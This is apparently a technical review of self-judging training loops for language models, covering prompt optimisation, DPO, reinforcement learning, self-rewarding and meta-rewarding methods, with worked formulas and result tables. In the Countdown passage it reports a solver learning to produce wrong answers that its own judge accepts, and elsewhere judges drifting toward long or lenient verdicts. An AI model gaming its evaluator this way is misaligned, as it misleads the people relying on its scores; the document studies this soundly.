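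A better prompt can also make training more effective, because a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. On a difficult search task, training alone raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 59.5 to only 60.2, but training after prompt optimisation raised it from 63.4 to 68.3.

One of the three tasks used a language model as judge. The model had to answer a private request with help from an outside model without revealing personal details to it. A separate, larger model scored both the answer and the leakage, and the task supplied a target response and a list of the private details. Llama scored 83.9 after either prompt optimisation or weight training alone and 86.5 after both. Qwen3-8B scored 83.3 after weight training alone and 81.1 after both. Scores varied by 4 or 5 points between runs with optimised prompts, so neither difference means much.

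In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) alternate between updating prompts and training the model with reinforcement learning. Every six training steps, they use the method of Agrawal and colleagues to update a set of prompts for the current model, then continue training with those prompts. On three tasks, this matched the best result of reinforcement learning alone in 1.4 to 3 times fewer steps. The projected performance ceilings were also 2.9 to 7.7 points higher, although these come from extending the curves beyond the end of training.

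Tiwari and colleagues keep task-specific lessons in the prompt so that the weights don't have to absorb them, which is the opposite of BetterTogether's approach to prompts. At equal performance, their models stayed closer to the starting model than those trained by reinforcement learning alone, and learned a second task better. After ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, one model's accuracy on a fact-checking task fell to almost zero within 40 steps of new training. The version trained with changing prompts learned the new task almost as well as an untrained copy. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) also reports that evolving prompts and training weights together works better than either alone.

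For complaint letters, the choice between the prompt and the weights may depend on how long a lesson will stay true. Stating a remedy is useful in almost any complaint, so that lesson could go into the weights. The 30-day limit applies in Britain and Parliament could change it, so it would be easier to maintain in the prompt. The main results of Tiwari and colleagues rely on external checks, so they don't show that a model could use its own verdicts to choose which lessons to keep.

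### The sequence without labels

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a version without labels. Qwen3-8B solved 30 mathematics problems and wrote general lessons from its solutions, without feedback on whether the solutions were correct. The researchers put these lessons in the prompt of a frozen copy of the model, the teacher. Another copy, the student, solved new problems without the lessons, and training moved its probabilities towards the teacher's.

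At each position in the student's solution, the training loss is

sum over tokens v of p_student(v) × log(p_student(v) / p_teacher(v)).

Suppose that in a complaint letter the student gives "refund" a probability of 0.8 and "replacement" 0.2, while a teacher with the 30-day rule in its prompt gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The loss is 0.8 × ln 2 + 0.2 × ln(1/3), or about 0.33, and it reaches zero when the two models' probabilities match. This method trains the student on the difference that the prompt makes to each word, so it doesn't require checking whether the finished answer is right, whereas BetterTogether trains on complete outputs that pass a check.

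Qwen3-8B solved 75.0% of the test problems without the lessons, 77.6% with them in the prompt, and 79.7% after training, again without them in the prompt. The trained model had practised on problems that the original model hadn't seen, which may explain why it did better than the model with the lessons. Ye and colleagues chose which saved version of the trained model to report by its test accuracy, so the 79.7% is probably somewhat too high. Writing out lessons mattered, because putting the raw solutions in the prompt instead lowered accuracy to 70.5% on a validation set.

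The teacher worked better when it stayed fixed. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the student reached 53.9% with a frozen teacher but only 18.8% when the teacher changed along with it. A self-play loop that updates its judge every round may face a similar problem, because the standard it trains towards keeps changing.

This experiment isn't the full sequence either, because no judge chose the lessons or the solutions. No published study appears to have used only a model's own verdicts to search for a prompt and then to select outputs for fine-tuning that model, and tested the result with an external check. The separate parts work under some conditions, but combining them would use the same judge twice. If the judge scores letters that wrongly demand a refund higher, the search will favour a prompt that produces them, and the judge will then select the most confident examples for training.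 BetterTogether avoids this because it uses labelled answers to remove wrong outputs before training.

Improving the prompt before training the model makes it easier to catch a judge's mistaken preference. After the search, the preference may appear as a line in the prompt, such as an instruction to insist that the law requires a refund, and a person who knows the 30-day rule can delete that line in seconds. Once the model has trained on the letters with the plain prompt put back, it keeps the habit without the instruction, and a person has to read the letters to find it.

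## Fine-tuning on the outputs the judge selects

A model can be trained on the judge's judgments through imitation, preference pairs or reinforcement learning. Each method uses a different part of the judgment, so the same judgments can produce different models.

### What each update does with eight marks

Take the eight complaint letters that received marks of 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 2. Imitation keeps the winner of best-of-N for each request and fine-tunes on it, which means maximising

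sum over requests of log p_new(winner | request).

The judge's marks only determine which letter wins. Fine-tuning gives a winner with a mark of 2 the same weight as a winner with a 5, unless developers set a minimum mark.

Suppose the model can write only these eight letters and is equally likely to write each one. In repeated batches of eight samples, the letter marked 5 is missing from (7/8)^8, or 34%, of the batches and wins the other 66%. A model that imitates the winners perfectly will write that letter 66% of the time.

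*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, trains on preference pairs, such as the 5 and the 2. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training, the reference:

margin = β × [log(p_new(winner) / p_ref(winner)) − log(p_new(loser) / p_ref(loser))]

loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^(−margin))).

The two models are identical at the start, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, if training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the margin rises to 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63.

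The loss depends only on how the two letters' probabilities have changed relative to each other. If the winner's probability halves while the loser's falls to an eighth, the margin is again 0.14. DPO can therefore make both letters rarer, and the lost probability goes to letters that the judge may never have marked. DPO also ignores the size of the difference between the marks, so it treats a 5 and a 4 like a 5 and a 2. Huang and colleagues describe self-improvement as "sharpening", which makes the answers a model rates highest more frequent, and they analyse a variant of DPO that uses the size of the difference. With β = 1, this variant aims to multiply the winner's odds against the loser by e^3, or about 20, for a difference of three marks, and by about 2.7 for a difference of one.

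Reinforcement learning can use every mark. Its usual objective is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the distance between the two models as the average of log(p_new / p_start) over the new model's answers. The best solution has an exact form:

p_new(answer) is proportional to p_start(answer) × e^(reward / β).

With the eight equally likely letters and β = 1, the probability of the letter marked 5 rises from 12.5% to 39%. Each letter marked 4 rises to 14%, each marked 3 falls to 5%, and the one marked 2 falls to 2%. With β = 0.5, the probability of the top letter reaches 68%, and it approaches 100% as β approaches zero.

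This table shows which letters each method trains on. The last column gives the advantages from Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares each mark with the group's average.

| Letter's mark | Imitation of the winner | DPO on the best and worst | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Target | Winner | +1.73 |
| 4 (three letters) | Unused | Unused | +0.58 each |
| 3 (three letters) | Unused | Unused | −0.58 each |
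| 2 | Unused | Loser | −1.73 |

Training on every score also means training on the judge's errors. The algorithm divides each score's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so a group split evenly between 4.0 and 4.1 gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as a group split evenly between 1 and 5. A random error of 0.1 in the judge's scores can therefore change the weights as much as a real difference in quality.

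Two brakes slow the model's movement. In the formula that Yang and colleagues give in their survey of reasoning models, each token contributes

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D,

where A is the answer's advantage and r is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled the answer. The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token in a good letter that had a probability of 0.30 earns nothing more once it passes 0.36, so a single batch can't move it far. D estimates the distance from the reference model over the whole of training. With q = p_ref / p_new, it equals q − log q − 1, which is 0.19 for a token whose probability has doubled and 0.31 for one whose probability has halved.

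### When imitation provably works

Neither brake helps a model find a good letter that it almost never writes. Huang and colleagues prove how much this limits sharpening. In their proofs, the judge's score is the probability that the starting model gives to an answer, and the best answer is the most probable one. Training succeeds on a request if the new model gives that answer with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ.

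A probability above one half is already enough for practical use. In an earlier example, a program that always took the most probable next word missed a letter with a probability of 0.36. If training raises that letter's probability above 0.5, each of its words becomes more probable than all the alternatives at that point combined, so the same program will find it.

The difficulty of getting there depends on *coverage*, meaning how much probability the starting model already gives to the best answers. Huang and colleagues measure it as

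C = average over requests of 1 / p_start(best answer | request).

A high C means poor coverage. For the letter with a probability of 0.36, the fraction is 2.8. Rare failures dominate the average. If the best answer has a probability of 0.0001 on one request in a hundred, those requests add 100 to C.

Suppose training uses n requests and N candidates for each. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, imitation of the winner fails on a share of requests no larger than

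log(M) / (δ × n) + C / N,

where M is the number of different models that training could produce. More requests reduce the first term, and more candidates reduce the second. Halving the failure rate takes twice as many of both, or four times as many samples in total. The proof assumes that one of those M models can reproduce the choices of best-of-N exactly.

Huang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can do much better if it only draws a fixed number of answers per request from the starting model and reads off their probabilities. This is because a judge can't select an answer that isn't among the samples. Fifty samples include an answer with a probability of 0.05 about 92% of the time, but one with a probability of 0.001 only 5% of the time. Raising that 5% to 95% would take about 3,000 samples. The program can avoid some of this sampling by drawing more answers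 on hard requests and stopping early on easy ones, in which case halving the failure rate only doubles the total number of samples.

Reinforcement learning depends on coverage in the same way when it learns only from the starting model's samples. It can work with two candidates per request, but the proof then requires the best answer to be clearly more probable than the runner-up. Imitation doesn't need this gap, because even a small advantage decides the winner. When the gap is large, reinforcement learning can have a strong effect. With log-probability as the reward and β = 1, the solution squares every probability and rescales the results, which raises the letter with probability 0.36 to about 0.68.

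Exploration can relax the coverage requirement. The XPO algorithm adds a bonus for trying answers unlike those it has already seen, and uses the rewards of the answers it tries to predict the rewards of others. If letters that name a remedy score well and so do letters that give a deadline, XPO can try a letter that does both, even if the starting model almost never writes one. The number of samples needed then depends on how complicated the pattern of rewards is, not on C.

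In a simplified type of model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of d known features, the number of samples imitation needs can grow exponentially with d, while the number exploration needs grows only as a fixed power of d. Language models are far more complicated, and Huang and colleagues call the example stylised. They did not test exploration in their experiments.

The researchers tested imitation by fine-tuning each model on the most probable of its 50 answers to each question. They then scored single random answers from the trained model against known answers, and did the same for the answers the starting model gave when it always chose the most probable next token. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% in relative terms on competition mathematics, 12% on a logic test and 2% on grade-school problems. Mistral-7B gained about 9% on competition mathematics, though its results varied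 widely and it spent roughly 90% of its training recovering from an initial drop.

These gains are probably larger than is typical, because the researchers chose four combinations of model and task on which best-of-50 had already worked well, and they report the best version saved during each run. The 50 samples almost always included a correct answer, but the score was often poor at picking it out. When GPT-3.5 answered grade-school problems, for example, the most probable answers tended to be short ones that skipped the working, and selecting them lowered accuracy. The experiments didn't include a model prompted to judge its answers, so they don't show whether selecting by written verdicts would have worked better.

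### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, had tried the loop with written verdicts earlier in 2024. They started from Llama 2 70B, a model without any fine-tuning, and trained it on examples from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations with answers that people had written and ranked. The model learned to respond from 3,200 requests with highly ranked answers, and to judge from 1,630 examples of judging. People had ranked the answers without explaining why, so a fine-tuned model wrote the explanations and marks, and the researchers kept those that put the answers in the same order as people had.

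The judge's prompt asked for a brief justification and a mark out of five, with one point for each of these:

- The answer is relevant to the request.
- It deals with a substantial part of the request.
- It covers the basics in a useful way.
- It is well organised, helpful and clearly from an AI assistant.
- It shows expert knowledge, suits the user and contains nothing superfluous.

The prompt's wording strongly affected how often the model agreed with people. With this prompt, and before any training on judging examples, the model ordered 65.1% of answer pairs as people did, compared with 26.6% for an earlier prompt that described five levels of quality and asked for the best fit.

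In each round, a separate, fixed version of Llama 2 wrote new requests. The model in training wrote four answers to each request and scored every answer three times. A program averaged the scores, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest and dropped ties. DPO then trained the model on the pairs. Anthropic's Claude 2 compared saved versions of the model to decide when to stop, but only the model's own scores determined the pairs.

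Yuan and colleagues describe three iterations, M1 to M3. M1 learned only from the human-derived examples, so two rounds of training used self-judgement, the first with 3,964 pairs and the second with 6,942.

| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 judging | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Pairs of answers ordered as people ordered them | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
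| Average length of answers, compared with M1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Harder school science (ARC-Challenge) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.4% |

The win rate doubled, which put M3 ahead of Claude 2 and one version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking of chatbots. GPT-4 judged M3 better than M2 in 47.7% of direct comparisons and worse in 12.5%, and the rest were ties.

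But M3's answers were also 2.3 times as long as M1's, and model judges tend to favour length. The win rate wasn't corrected for length, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from better answers rather than longer ones. The researchers also compared answers to 50 requests themselves without knowing which model had written them, and later versions again did better against a model fine-tuned only on the human-written answers. This partly supports GPT-4's verdicts, although the sample was small and people can favour long answers too.

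Results on the tests with known answers were less encouraging. Between M1 and M3, scores on three of the four tests in the table fell by 2.6 to 4.4 points, and the fourth stayed level. Yuan and colleagues describe performance on such tests as roughly maintained and note that their training requests had little to do with them. Mathematics and logical reasoning were also among the categories that didn't improve on AlpacaEval. The loop evidently changed how the model presented information in a way that GPT-4 and a few people preferred, but there is no sign that it made the model right more often.

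The judge also improved, mostly because of human data. Training on the judging examples raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two rounds of self-training added three more points. When the researchers left out the judging examples, the judge's scores clustered at 4, the two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 usable pairs, and the resulting models were much weaker. Later methods such as Meta-Rewarding train the model's judging directly.

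Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 11,254 of its own answers that the judge had given a perfect 5. This did not improve the model, which won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%. DPO on the best and worst of four answers did improve it. Perhaps a perfect score from this judge gave little information about what made an answer good, while the difference between the best and worst answers showed what the model could change.

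### Practice problems without an answer key

Integration suits self-judging unusually well because finding an integral can take ingenuity, while checking one only requires differentiating it by fixed rules. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) used this asymmetry in a method called reinforcement learning from self reward (RLSR). Qwen2.5-7B generated about 9,000 practice integrals and solved them, and a frozen copy of the model assigned the rewards. The judge received only the question and the final answer, so a persuasive explanation from the solver couldn't affect the reward.

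The trained model scored 43% on the 2025 qualifying test for the MIT Integration Bee, a university contest, against 42% for GPT-4o. The researchers checked the final answers by hand because the starting model often made formatting errors that an algebra program would have marked wrong. They report an improvement of 8% over the starting model. If that means percentage points, the trained model solved between one and two more problems on a 20-problem test.

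Results from a related system suggest that a better check would have helped. *LADDER* (2025), by two of the same researchers, generates practice integrals in the same way but checks solutions numerically. A 7B model trained with it reached 73% on the same contest, and 90% after further practice on variants of the test questions it had missed. The starting models may have differed, so the 30-point difference between 43% and 73% doesn't isolate the effect of self-judging.

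Simonds and colleagues provide more convincing evidence from a simpler task, the number puzzle Countdown, in which the model has to reach a target by combining given numbers, for example 7 × 3 − 2 = 19. They compared training on the model's own verdicts with training on a program's verdicts. With the most explicit of four judging prompts, both raised performance by about 20% over the starting model. With the other three prompts, the solver learned to produce wrong answers that the same judge accepted.

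Simonds and colleagues also found that the judge's verdicts didn't have to be perfect. On a set of simpler integrals, the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates were both around 10%, and the solver still improved. In another experiment, which wasn't self-play, GPT-4o judged a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned from DeepSeek's reasoning model. The solver's accuracy rose from 50% to 67%, although GPT-4o could solve only 42% of the problems. This confirms that a judge can help a solver that is better than the judge at solving the problems.

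### Rubrics for health questions

Health advice can't be checked the way an integral can, by differentiating it. In *Compute as Teacher*, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026) had a model write its own standard for each question. The model samples eight answers, and a frozen copy of it from before training combines them into one, keeping the strong points and resolving contradictions. The frozen copy then turns the combined answer into a rubric of at least five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the answer recommends seeing a doctor. The reward for each of the eight answers is the share of criteria it meets, and the model is trained on these rewards by reinforcement learning, with a small penalty for diverging from the starting model.

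The researchers tested three models on 500 conversations from HealthBench, with its physicians' rubrics. They also tried other ways of learning from the combined answers:

| Model | Before training | Imitating the combined answers | Reinforcement learning with its own rubrics | Reinforcement learning with physicians' rubrics | Reinforcement learning on a match with the combined answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
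| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

The models' own rubrics raised scores by 4 to 9 points out of 100, about as much as physicians' rubrics did on two of the three models and more on the third. Imitation barely helped, as in Yuan and colleagues' experiment with perfect marks, although the two training runs also differed in other settings. The form of the verdict can matter a lot, since Llama 3.1 8B finished well below its starting score when the judge had to decide whether an answer was equivalent to the combined one (last column).

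GPT-4o, not the model being trained, judged the answers in these experiments. It checked them against the rubrics during training and also applied the physicians' rubrics in the test. The physicians' criteria are independent of the model being trained, but any tendency in how GPT-4o grades answers affected both scores. The researchers penalised answers longer than 750 tokens, which limits one obvious way to get a higher score from GPT-4o.

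One smaller experiment comes closer to self-play, with Llama 3.1 8B as both the model in training and the judge of its rubrics. It scored 0.48 when a larger Llama model marked the test. With the stronger Llama 3.3 70B as the judge in training, it scored 0.54. Jayalath and colleagues give no starting score under that marking, so how much the model gained from self-judging is unknown.

On competition mathematics, answers earned a reward for matching the combined solution, without a judge. Accuracy measured against the known answers rose from 42% to 56% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 70% to 78% for Gemma and from 78% to 83% for Qwen. The models practised on the 500 test problems without seeing the correct solutions, so the result shows improvement on those problems but not necessarily on others.

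Large developers have also used models to judge their own answers during training. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its 2025 model Kimi K2 with the model as its own critic on open-ended requests. The critic compares pairs of answers against rubrics, some written by people, and also trains on tasks with checkable results to keep its judgement accurate. Kimi K2 achieved strong results, but Moonshot AI's technical report doesn't separate the effect of this step from the rest of training, so how much self-criticism contributed is unclear.

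### Preferring the answer written with a hint

Preference pairs can also be made without a judge's verdict. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a model for open-ended writing with no judge. One copy, the proposer, writes a request and a short hint. The other, the generator, answers the request once without the hint and once with it. DPO then treats the answer written with the hint as the winner and the other as the loser. As in BetterTogether, the training data leaves out the extra help, so the generator has to learn to do without it.

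To find useful hints, the method measures how much each one changes the generator's view of its unaided answer:

δ = average over the answer's tokens of [log p(token | request) − log p(token | request, hint)].

Suppose the model writes a complaint letter without a hint and gives the word "refund" a probability of 0.8. If a hint to count the days since purchase lowers that probability to 0.2, the token contributes log 4, or 1.39. Averaged over a letter of 200 tokens where nothing else changes, this gives a δ of about 0.007. Reinforcement learning rewards the proposer for a high δ and penalizes long hints and repeated requests.

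To train the generator, however, the program keeps only the half of the pairs with the lower δ. The researchers argue that a very large shift may mean the hint gave the answer away, and that training on it could pull the model too far from its starting point. The choice made little difference. After one round, Qwen3-8B averaged 35.0 across seven scores when trained on the lower half, 34.7 on all the pairs and 34.0 on the upper half. The upper-half average was no better than the model's average before training.

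After two rounds, Qwen3-8B's average had risen from 34.0 to 35.4 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 42.8 to 43.9. Four of the seven scores come from a single test of following instructions that a program can check. The larger gains were on different tasks for each model:

| Model and test | Before training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 7.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, chat | 8.9% | 8.5% |
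| Llama-3.1-8B, competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 24.1% | 27.9% |

The chat scores are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length, as judged by a much larger Qwen model. Mathematics is scored against known answers, and Qwen's gain of 5.2 points is about one and a half problems out of 30. Neither model improved much on both chat and mathematics, and Qwen got slightly worse at chat even though most of its training pairs came from requests for advice, writing and other open-ended help.

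Removing the judge also removes the step that could reject a bad hint. The method provably works in an idealised setting if the answer written with the hint is nearly always the better one, but the program never compares the two answers to check this. If the proposer wrongly hints that the law guarantees a refund after 35 days, the letter that insists on a refund is treated as the preferred answer, and DPO trains the generator to write such a letter without the hint.

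## Training the judge alongside the generator

G-Zero removes the judge, but most self-play loops keep one and freeze it while the generator changes every round.

Suppose a fixed judge checks whether complaint letters name a remedy, set a date and stay polite. In the first round, the generator writes eight letters and some fail each check, so their marks differ. After a few rounds of training, all eight pass. The letters may still differ in ways that matter, such as whether they ask for a remedy the shop owes after 35 days, but this judge gives them all the same mark.

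*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) includes a short derivation of why training then stalls. If an update moves a small share of probability ε from letter B to letter A, the average mark changes by

ε × (mark of A − mark of B).

If the generator moves 1% of its probability from a letter the judge scores 3 to one it scores 5, the average score rises by 0.02. If the judge gives both letters a 5, the average doesn't change. A judge can do well on a standard test and still give both letters the same score. *EvoRS* (2026) points out that the judge has to distinguish between the answers the current generator writes to the same request, and that a fixed test doesn't contain those answers.

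In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of freezing the judge. They trained two copies of Qwen3-4B for ten rounds, one to set tasks and one to answer them, with a separate scoring model as the judge. When they retrained the judge every round, the average score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tests with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended tests. With a frozen judge, the generator improved at the same pace for three rounds and then levelled off, finishing at 52.7 and 16.4. Its gains were still about four-fifths as large as with the retrained judge on checkable tests and three-fifths as large on open-ended ones.

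### A judge for the judgements

Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop trained the model only on pairs of answers, so any improvement in its judging was a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) added pairs of judgements to the training data. The same model writes the answers, judges them, and then compares its own judgements as a *meta-judge*.

Training started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was first fine-tuned on the earlier project's judging examples, drawn from human rankings. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 requests and gave every answer 11 separate marks out of five. The answer's score was the average of those marks.

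Because the judge favours long answers, the program doesn't simply pair the highest score with the lowest. It treats all scores between

highest − ρ × (highest − lowest)

and the highest as equally good, and picks the shortest answer among them as the winner. In the same way, it picks the longest answer from a band at the bottom as the loser. Suppose the complaint letters score between 2.6 and 4.6, and ρ is 0.1. Every letter with at least 4.4 then counts as equally good, so a plain letter of 120 words with a 4.5 beats a 400-word letter with a 4.6.

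The pairs of judgements take four steps:

1. For each request, the program selects the answer whose 11 marks vary most, since the judge is least certain about it.
2. The meta-judge reads two judgements of that answer, together with the rubric, and names the more accurate one. It does this for every pair of judgements in both orders.
3. The program corrects for position. If the judgement shown first wins 60% of the time, a win from first place counts 0.4 and a win from second place counts 0.6.
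4. The program calculates a strength for each judgement, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and pairs the strongest with the weakest. It drops the pair if the winning judgement is too long.

The first two rounds of DPO trained the model on pairs of answers and pairs of judgements, and the last two used only pairs of answers. The table compares the results with those of self-rewarding, which used the same length control but no pairs of judgements. AlpacaEval 2 measures the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length, and Arena-Hard uses harder questions. GPT-4 judged the answers in both benchmarks.

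| Stage | AlpacaEval 2, self-rewarding | AlpacaEval 2, meta-rewarding | Arena-Hard, self-rewarding | Arena-Hard, meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 22.9% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| After the human-ranked examples | 25.5% | 25.5% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 23.2% | 25.1% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 26.3% | 27.4% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
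| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 27.3% | 29.1% |

Meta-rewarding raised the score from 22.9% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 20.6% to 29.1% on Arena-Hard. Most of that gain didn't depend on training the judge, since self-rewarding, which doesn't include that training step, finished about 4 points lower on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.8 points lower on Arena-Hard. Each Arena-Hard score has a margin of error of about 2 points.

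It's also unclear how much the judge improved. On 170 pairs of answers, agreement with GPT-4 rose from 56.0% for the starting model to 57.4% for the final model. When each model picked its own best and worst of seven answers, agreement rose from 55.8% to 64.5%, but the self-rewarding model reached 64.4% without training on judgements. Agreement with human rankings rose at first but lost some of that improvement in later rounds.

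### What anchors the top level

None of the four rounds uses a verdict from outside the model. The meta-judge is the same model with a different prompt, so if the model gets the refund rule wrong in its letter, it may also choose the judgement that rates the letter as legally accurate. Adding a judge for the meta-judge wouldn't help, because it would make the same mistake.

But a meta-judge can make the judge more consistent. Suppose only three of the 11 judgements mention that a letter never names a remedy. The meta-judge can rate these three higher because they apply the rubric correctly, and training then makes such judgements more common. This is sharpening applied to judging, and it helps only if the judgements the model rates higher are better.

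Wu and colleagues' meta-judge became less reliable with training. When two judgements gave the same answer different marks, it chose the one with the higher mark 63% of the time at first and 97.7% of the time after one round. Training also made the judge more lenient. Over two rounds, its average mark for answers from the same untrained Llama model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7. The researchers report that the meta-judge's growing bias towards whichever judgement came first hindered further improvement in the third round.

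The method therefore ties the judge to human preferences mainly through the human rankings used before the first round and the fixed, human-written rubric. These give the judge a reasonable starting point, but the loop cannot detect when the judge's decisions move away from what people prefer.

### Learning to verify with an answer key

Known answers can supply that correction. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used them to test whether learning to solve problems also teaches a model to verify solutions, and whether the reverse is true.

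Researchers trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on mathematics problems in two ways, each for 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. In the first, the model earned a reward when its answer matched the known one. In the second, the model wrote solutions and judged whether they were correct. A program labelled each solution using the known answer, and the model earned a reward only when its verdict matched the label. Half of the solutions in each batch were correct, so always saying "correct" would have been right only half the time. The researchers also tried alternating between the two methods.

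The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests, and then the share of correct verdicts on solutions written by another model, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

| Model | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to verify | Solving, after alternating | Verdicts, before training | Verdicts, after training to solve | Verdicts, after training to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
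| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained to verify solutions solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and they wrote much less. The 7B model averaged 1,152 tokens per problem after learning to verify, compared with 4,458 after learning to solve. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model trained to verify detects its errors sooner and uses less text on checks that change nothing. To test this, they planted mistakes in partly finished solutions and had models continue them. The model trained to verify recovered more often than the others.

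Training to solve did little to improve verification in the two smaller models, and it made the 3B model worse at it. But the 7B model's verdicts improved almost as much after training to solve as after training to verify. The asymmetry may therefore be weaker in larger models, at least when they judge another model's work. Lu and colleagues had found that reasoning training helps models detect other models' errors more than their own.

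In this experiment, the judge's reward comes entirely from an external check. Each label gives the model information about its own mistakes that it might not have discovered alone, so the experiment can't show that training a model to judge complaint letters without an answer key would make it write better ones. It does suggest that training the judge can directly improve the generator when both use the same weights.

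### Critics that change with the generator

Chu and colleagues trained their judge without an answer key by assuming that some ways of producing an answer are better than others. In one kind of training pair, an answer from the copy trained to answer tasks ranks above one from the copy trained only to set them. In the other, an answer the models produce by splitting a task into parts, solving each part and combining the results ranks above one written in a single attempt. Because the labels don't depend on the judge's scores, the judge can't directly reinforce its own mistakes.

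The assumed order was often wrong at first. Leaving out ties, Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with 88% of the first kind of pair in the first round and about 66% later. It agreed with only 21% of the second kind in the first round, fewer than half until the fourth round, and 70–80% in later rounds. If Claude was right, the second kind initially trained the judge to prefer worse answers. Even so, leaving out these pairs lowered the final score more than leaving out the first kind. Training did not use Claude's verdicts, but it did depend partly on external checks, because the researchers stopped when average test scores began to fall. The judge was also an existing scoring model, so its judgments drew on earlier training.

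*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic that gives advice instead of scores. The critic and the generator both start as Qwen3-8B. The critic writes four critiques of a draft, and the generator revises the draft once for each critique. A much larger frozen model, gpt-oss-120B, then scores each critique from 1 to 10 on whether it identified a real weakness, whether the generator followed it, and whether that aspect of the text improved. These scores are the critic's reward. Advice to make a complaint letter "more persuasive" would score low even if the revised letter were better, because the improvement couldn't be traced to the advice.

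DPO next trains the generator to prefer its improved revisions to its drafts, and the two steps alternate for three rounds. On WritingBench, a test of writing scored by a model, the generator improved from 72.3 to 75.4 with an untrained gpt-oss-120B critic, to 76.0 with a critic trained once in advance, and to 76.7 with a critic that kept adapting. Continued adaptation added only 0.7 points of the 4.4-point gain, but in a blind comparison on 50 requests, three students preferred the version with the adapting critic on 36 and the other version on five.

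The critic's reward in this training is a stronger model's opinion, with no external check. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the same best critique as gpt-oss-120B for 89.5% of 200 requests, so the reward doesn't depend much on one model's peculiarities, but both models could share a bias. *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning* avoids using a stronger model by rewarding critiques that help other copies of the same model improve their solutions. The copies have to judge what counts as an improvement, because there is no outside judge and there are no known answers.

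In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), task results determine which judging criteria to keep. The model's weights stay fixed, and the method improves an agent's *harness*, meaning its prompts, tools, memory and control code. The model reads its failed attempts and writes criteria for recurring faults, then checks attempts against these criteria without seeing which attempts succeeded. A program prioritizes criteria that failed attempts violate and successful ones meet, and retires those that stop being informative. The top ten criteria guide the next changes to the harness, and the program accepts these changes only if they raise the score on a separate set of tasks.

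With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this raised average performance on unseen tasks from 44.2% to 53.7%. The same loop reached 45.8% without a rubric and 44.4% with its first rubric frozen. The frozen rubric did better than no rubric in three of the five areas tested, but large losses in coding and office work brought its average down.

Outcomes can also be used to train a scoring model's weights. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) retrains its scoring model on judgements consistent with the final outcome.

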